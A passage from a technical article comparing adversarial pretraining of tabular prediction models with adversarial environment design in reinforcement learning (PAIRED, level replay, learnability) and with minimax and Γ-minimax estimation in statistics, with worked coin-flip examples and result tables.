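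Nobody appears to have measured whether generator-level training helps against such attacks. Djilani and colleagues tested no model trained with a generator adversary, and the papers on RTFM, RAD-TFM and APT evaluate their models only on ordinary data. Even fine-tuning directly on altered rows changed little, which is a reason to doubt that generator-level training would help. But that fine-tuning was brief and used a very low learning rate, so it is weak evidence about an adversary that acts throughout pretraining. APT's trained models are public, so anyone could run the same attack on them and on the original TabPFN.

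## Comparison with adversarial environments and minimax statistics

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect rewards in an environment, such as a maze. An adversary that designs the maze plays the same role as one that chooses a generator's settings. In statistics, the corresponding opponent is "nature", an imaginary player who chooses the data's distribution.

### Adversaries that push a robot

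*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) trains an agent to perform tasks with a simulated robot while an adversary disturbs it. At each time step, the agent chooses how to move the joints and the adversary chooses a force to apply, for example to the feet. The agent receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r. Training alternates between the two, updating one while the other is frozen.

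The adversary was meant to prepare the agent for differences between the simulator and reality. Extra friction, for instance, acts like a force against the direction of motion. The adversary never changed the robots' mass or friction during training, but when Pinto and colleagues changed them in tests, agents trained against it generally kept more of their reward than agents trained without it. In the unchanged simulator, the best policy's average reward rose from 5,093 to 5,444 on a two-legged cheetah and from 5,418 to 5,854 on a walking robot, but hardly changed on three other tasks.

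This adversary maximises raw loss, so its force needs a limit. Pinto and colleagues note that a strong enough adversary can always stop the agent from completing the task. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), the adversary can also learn faster than the agent, which makes training unstable. That paper divides the agent's accumulated cost by the accumulated squared force, so pushing harder helps the adversary only if the cost rises by a larger proportion than the squared force.

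### PAIRED and the second agent

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, replaced raw loss with regret, the counterpart of the optimality gap. Their adversary builds a maze by placing the agent, the goal and then one obstacle at a time. If it were rewarded for the agent's failures alone, it could simply wall off the goal. Their method, PAIRED, therefore adds a second agent, the antagonist, which tries the same mazes. The adversary's reward is

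$$\text{estimated regret} = \max_j U(\tau^A_j) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} U(\tau^P_j),$$

where U is the total reward in one attempt, and $\tau^A_j$ and $\tau^P_j$ are the j-th attempts by the antagonist and by the agent being trained (the protagonist). In an impossible maze both agents fail, so the adversary gains nothing.

| Role | PAIRED | RTFM |
|---|---|---|
| Model being trained | Protagonist | TabPFN v2 |
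| Adversary's choice | Start, goal and obstacles | Generator settings |
| Estimate of the best possible result | Antagonist's best attempt | Lowest loss of several baseline models |
| Source of that estimate | An agent trained alongside the protagonist | Models fitted afresh to each table |

The antagonist has the same limitation as the baselines, because a solvable maze that neither agent can solve has an estimated regret of zero. But using the antagonist's best attempt is less likely to overestimate regret than using the lowest of several measured baseline losses. In a maze without randomness, an optimal agent could repeat even the luckiest attempt, so the estimate does not exceed the true regret on average. A baseline's low loss on one set of test rows may be due to luck and may not recur on new rows.

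Dennis and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, minimizing the worst-case regret leads to success wherever success is possible. Suppose every success earns between 0.8 and 1 and every failure between 0 and 0.1. A policy that succeeds in every solvable maze has a regret of at most 0.2, while one that fails in some solvable maze has a regret of at least 0.7 there. Minimax regret therefore selects the first kind of policy if one exists. Dennis and colleagues also show that the protagonist has the lowest possible worst-case regret if the three networks reach an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist respond optimally as a team, though training may not reach such an equilibrium.

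Agents trained with PAIRED solved two difficult hand-designed mazes in 40% and 18% of attempts. Agents trained against a raw-loss adversary solved them in 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither. Each figure comes from only five training runs with ten attempts each, so the exact rates are uncertain.

Dennis and colleagues also compared the two objectives on a simulated hopping robot, gradually raising the adversary's strength to match the robot's own. The raw-loss adversary then drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, whereas PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible.

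### When high regret does not help learning

Later methods mostly dropped the learned adversary. Prioritized level replay draws random environments, or levels, and keeps those with the highest estimated regret for further training. ACCEL also makes small random changes to the levels it has kept. Neither method uses an antagonist to estimate regret. Two common scores are used instead. MaxMC compares the highest reward the agent has ever obtained on a level with the reward it expects, and positive value loss averages how much better than expected the agent does.

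Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested whether these scores find useful levels. They measured usefulness by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. A one-weight example shows the reason for this formula. If p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), then

$$\frac{dp}{dw} = p(1-p),$$

so a small change in the weight w raises the success rate most when p is 0.5. It achieves almost nothing when the agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

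| Success rate on a solvable level | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Rutherford and colleagues collected 2,500 levels of a robot-navigation task, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 100%. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly positively with success rate, so it tended to favour levels the agent had already mastered. Positive value loss correlated only weakly with learnability. The researchers suspect that the agent, which sees little of its surroundings, predicts its own rewards badly.

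The estimates of regret were more at fault than regret itself. When Rutherford and colleagues used the true success rate p and allowed only solvable levels, choosing levels by 1 − p worked about as well as choosing them by learnability. Without the restriction to solvable levels, this method did poorly. They did not test PAIRED's antagonist, so the criticism applies directly only to the two later scores.

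Their own method samples 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability and draws half of each training batch from them. On each agent's worst levels, it outperformed the methods based on estimated regret. They found these levels by running each agent ten times on each of 10,000 solvable levels, then ran the agent on them again so that bad luck in the first runs would not distort the result.

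*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) uses T-shaped mazes to show that learning can stall even when regret is exact. The goal is at the left or right end, but the agent cannot see which. A correct turn earns 1 and a wrong turn −1, so the agent can do no better than guess, which earns 0 on average. An agent that knew where the goal was would earn 1, so the regret stays at 1. In ordinary mazes, where success earns 0.9 and failure earns nothing, the regret is at most 0.9. The adversary therefore keeps choosing T-mazes, and the agent may never learn to solve the ordinary ones.

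RTFM's estimated gap can stay positive for a similar reason when the best baseline varies from table to table, although the entropy limit keeps some of the training in other regions. Beukman and colleagues instead propose holding the agent's behaviour fixed in situations that arise in the highest-regret levels, then starting a new game on the remaining levels.

Researchers still disagree about which score is best. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) also finds regret impractical and points out that learnability is the variance of a success-or-failure reward. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability to choose levels. But *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that learnability scores feasible settings as zero if the agent has not yet solved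 them.

Papers also disagree about the difficulty of the levels that PAIRED chooses. Dennis and colleagues argue that if faster solutions earn more reward, regret favours the easiest maze that the protagonist fails, because the antagonist earns most there. *PACE* (2026) argues that PAIRED tends to choose levels beyond the agent's current stage. It proposes instead making a trial update on each level, scoring the level, and then discarding the new weights.

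*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) instead builds a better estimate of regret. Suppose the agent expects a reward of 0.3 from the start, but during one attempt it reaches a position from which it expects 0.8. If nothing is random and these expectations are accurate, an optimal agent could repeat the same steps and earn at least 0.8, so the regret at the start is at least 0.5 (ignoring any discount for later rewards). In practice the expectations are estimates, so Mead and colleagues average over many steps and give a score of zero to levels that the agent has never solved.

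They tested the estimate in mazes where the agent sometimes had to find a key and unlock a door. Level replay did very badly with either of the older scores, but with the new one it beat the other existing methods. Training on levels with high learnability also did poorly. The best results came from combining the new score with a generator that builds each maze as the agent explores it, though this took about four times as long to train as replay.

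A tabular model is less likely to get stuck on regions where it always fails, because cross-entropy gives a useful gradient even when every prediction is wrong. Gaps that training cannot close are the greater concern. *PACE*'s trial updates suggest testing for such gaps by briefly training a copy of the model on a region and measuring whether its loss falls on new tables from that region.

### Wald's game

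Dennis and colleagues trace the raw-loss adversary to the statistician Abraham Wald and minimax regret to Leonard Savage. In Wald's game, the statistician chooses an estimator, a rule that turns data into an estimate, and nature chooses the true parameter. The statistician's penalty is the risk, which is the estimator's expected loss. A minimax estimator has the lowest possible worst-case risk.

Suppose a coin has an unknown probability p of heads, and X is the number of heads in n = 4 flips. With squared error as the loss, somebody who knew p would have no loss at all, so the risk is already a regret. The obvious estimator is the sample proportion, X/4, whose risk is p(1 − p)/4. The minimax estimator is (X + 1)/6. Its risk is its variance plus its squared bias:

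$$\frac{4p(1-p)}{36} + \left(\frac{4p+1}{6}-p\right)^2 = \frac{4p(1-p)+(1-2p)^2}{36} = \frac{1}{36}.$$

The risk is the same for every coin, so nature has nothing to gain from choosing one over another.

No estimator has a lower worst-case risk. To prove this, suppose p is drawn at random from a prior. The Bayes estimator for that prior is the one with the lowest average risk under it, and for squared error it is the average of p given the data. If p is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the Bayes estimator is (X + 1)/6. An estimator whose risk was below 1/36 for every coin would have a lower average risk under this prior than (X + 1)/6, which is impossible.

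The uniform prior is also the least favourable prior, meaning the one that makes the best estimator's average risk highest. Under any other prior, the statistician could still use (X + 1)/6 and have an average risk of 1/36.

| Probability of heads | Risk of X/4 | Risk of (X + 1)/6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.0278 |
| 0.1 | 0.0225 | 0.0278 |
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0278 |

The minimax estimator reduces the risk by more than half for a fair coin, but raises it by 23% for a coin with p = 0.1 and makes it 11 times higher for one with p = 0.01. Guarding against the worst case therefore increases the risk for anyone who studies rare events.

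More data can make this protection less worthwhile. With 100 flips, the minimax estimator is (X + 5)/110. Its constant risk of 0.00207 is only 17% below the sample proportion's risk for a fair coin, but 2.3 times the sample proportion's risk at p = 0.1. The least favourable prior now concentrates around 0.5, where random variation in the flips makes p hardest to estimate.

Another approach is to compare an estimator with the best that someone with more information could achieve. *Adapting to Misspecification* (Armstrong, Kline and Sun, 2024) applies this to two estimates of how an extra newspaper affects voter turnout. The first is unbiased, with a standard error of 0.14 percentage points. The second is more precise, with a standard error of 0.09, but may be biased. The authors combine them so that the mean squared error is never more than 44% above that of an oracle who knows a limit on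 the bias. The usual approach, which keeps the second estimate unless a test rejects it, can have an error 118% above the oracle's. If the second estimate is unbiased, the combined estimate has about 40% less error than the first.

A developer could choose RAD-TFM's limit ρ in a similar way, by training models with several limits and comparing each model with the best one on each kind of validation data. The developer would then pick the model whose largest relative shortfall is smallest.

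### Γ-minimax estimation

Statisticians often know something about which priors are plausible, but not enough to choose one. Γ-minimax estimation, which Qiu and Luedtke (2020), in *Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge*, trace to Herbert Robbins in 1951, lets nature choose only from a set Γ of priors:

$$\min_d \max_{\pi\in\Gamma} \mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi}\left[R(d,p)\right].$$

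Here d is the estimator and R is its risk. The solution is the Bayes estimator if Γ contains a single prior, and the ordinary minimax estimator if Γ contains every prior.

For example, suppose coins come from a factory where the average probability of heads is 0.1, but nobody knows how much it varies from coin to coin. The Γ-minimax estimator for four flips is then (X + 0.2)/6, whose risk is

$$\frac{4p(1-p)+(0.2-2p)^2}{36} = \frac{3.2p+0.04}{36}.$$

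This is linear in p, so its average depends only on the average of p. It is 0.01 for every prior in Γ, compared with 0.0278 for (X + 1)/6 and up to 0.0225 for X/4. No estimator can improve on 0.01, because (X + 0.2)/6 is the Bayes estimator for one of these priors, the beta distribution with parameters 0.2 and 1.8.

The advantage disappears if Γ is wrong. For a factory whose coins all have p = 0.9, the risk would be 0.081, almost three times that of (X + 1)/6.

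RAD-TFM also limits the adversary to a set of priors: the mixtures of settings whose KL divergence from P is at most ρ. Qiu and Luedtke use limits on averages, as in the factory example, and apply them to very general models. Their algorithm approximates the possible distributions by a finite grid, solves the game on the grid, then adds points and repeats. They prove that, under certain conditions, the solutions approach a Γ-minimax estimator. Choosing new points at random could make the algorithm far too slow in high dimensions, so they use a guided sampling method.

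### Pretraining and the least favourable prior

Suppose a network is pretrained on generated tables drawn from a training distribution Q. Given the labelled rows D and a new row x, the Bayes predictor for Q computes the label probabilities by averaging over every generator that might have produced D. Expected cross-entropy is lowest when the network outputs exactly these probabilities, so a flexible enough network, trained for long enough, would approach the Bayes predictor.

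Its average loss would then be the conditional entropy $H_Q(Y\mid X,D)$. A least favourable prior for raw loss makes this as large as possible, which favours noisy labels. For the optimality gap, the program also subtracts the entropy that would remain if the generator φ were known. If the rows are independent given φ, the result is

$$H_Q(Y\mid X,D)-\mathbb{E}_\phi\left[H_\phi(Y\mid X)\right] = I_Q(Y;\phi\mid X,D).$$

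The right side is the mutual information between the label and the generator. It measures how much knowing the generator would improve predictions that already use the labelled rows. A least favourable prior for the gap therefore gives more weight to generators that are hard to identify from those rows but lead to different predictions.

An adversary over generator parameters searches for such a prior by working against the current network. Let δ(W, Q) be the average gap of a network W on tables from Q, and suppose training reaches an equilibrium (W*, Q*), in which neither side can improve its result alone. For any other permitted distribution Q,

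$$\min_W \delta(W,Q) \le \delta(W^*,Q) \le \delta(W^*,Q^*) = \min_W \delta(W,Q^*).$$

The best network for Q has a gap no larger than that of the best network for Q*, so Q* is least favourable. Before equilibrium, Q shows only where the current network is weak. RTFM also subtracts the lowest baseline loss instead of the true entropy, so even at equilibrium its distribution would be least favourable only relative to those baselines.

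*Learning Minimax Estimators via Online Learning* uses the same connection in reverse. Its algorithm combines Bayes estimators for many priors into a minimax estimator and returns a least favourable prior.

### Learning to predict against an adversary

Luedtke, Chung and Sofrygin (2020), in *Adversarial Monte Carlo Meta-Learning of Optimal Prediction Procedures*, trained a network in this way two years before the first TabPFN. The network takes a table of labelled rows and a new row, and predicts a numerical label in one pass. The adversary is a second network that turns random noise into the parameters of a data source. Each iteration has two steps:

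1. Draw a source from the adversary and a table from that source. Adjust the predictor to reduce its squared error.
2. Draw a new source and table. Adjust the adversary to increase the error.

The error is the distance between the prediction and the true average label for the new row, which is known because the program created the source. Random label noise therefore does not count as a weakness, and the method needs no baselines to estimate the lowest possible loss. Luedtke and colleagues warn that the adversary's gradient can be wrong for categorical columns or labels, the same difficulty that APT addresses with soft discretization. They suggest a gradient estimate that does not require differentiable data.

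Luedtke and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, at least one Γ-minimax predictor ignores the order of the rows and columns and adjusts correctly to changes of units. They built these properties into the predictor network. In one set of tests, removing the requirement to ignore row order multiplied the error by four to seven.

They first tested linear relationships in tables with ten columns, only one of which affected the label. The test sources had either the strongest effect allowed or effects of varied strength. The table gives the mean squared error. The lasso is a form of linear regression that shrinks weak effects towards zero.

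| Method | Strongest effect, 100 rows | Varied effects, 100 rows | Strongest effect, 500 rows | Varied effects, 500 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear regression | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Lasso | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Network trained on 100-row tables | 0.02 | 0.11 | under 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Network trained on 500-row tables | 0.02 | 0.07 | under 0.01 | 0.04 |

The networks did best on the strongest effects, but the lasso had lower error on the harder of the two tests at both table sizes. A minimax predictor's worst-case error should be no higher than the lasso's, so training probably did not reach the minimax solution. Luedtke and colleagues also suspect this, because the network trained on 100-row tables had higher error on tables of that size than the other network did. When up to five columns affected the label, a network trained on tables of the same size as the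 test tables did at least as well as both standard methods.

The second experiment used curved relationships. The standard method here was the fused lasso additive model (FLAM), which fits a separate curve for each column and adds them up. The networks had an advantage because their training reflected how many columns could matter. The table shows each method's error on the worst of four test scenarios.

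| Columns that matter | Rows | FLAM | Network trained on 100-row tables | Network trained on 500-row tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 500 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.76 | 1.20 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 500 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.15 |

The network trained on 500-row tables had a lower worst error than FLAM in every row. The other network did much worse than FLAM when four columns mattered, even on tables of the size it had trained on.

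Luedtke and colleagues also used three real datasets, on the toxicity of chemicals to fish, the noise of aircraft wings and the drag of yachts. They added columns of random noise to bring each table to ten columns, and gave each method 100 rows to learn from. The linear networks usually did worse than the lasso. The networks trained on curves did poorly on the fish and wing data but well on the yacht data.

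A weighted combination of four networks had the lowest or second-lowest error in every test. However, the comparison included no similar combination of standard methods, so much of this result may come from combining several predictors. The experiments also lacked a network trained on a fixed prior, which would have shown how much the adversary contributed.
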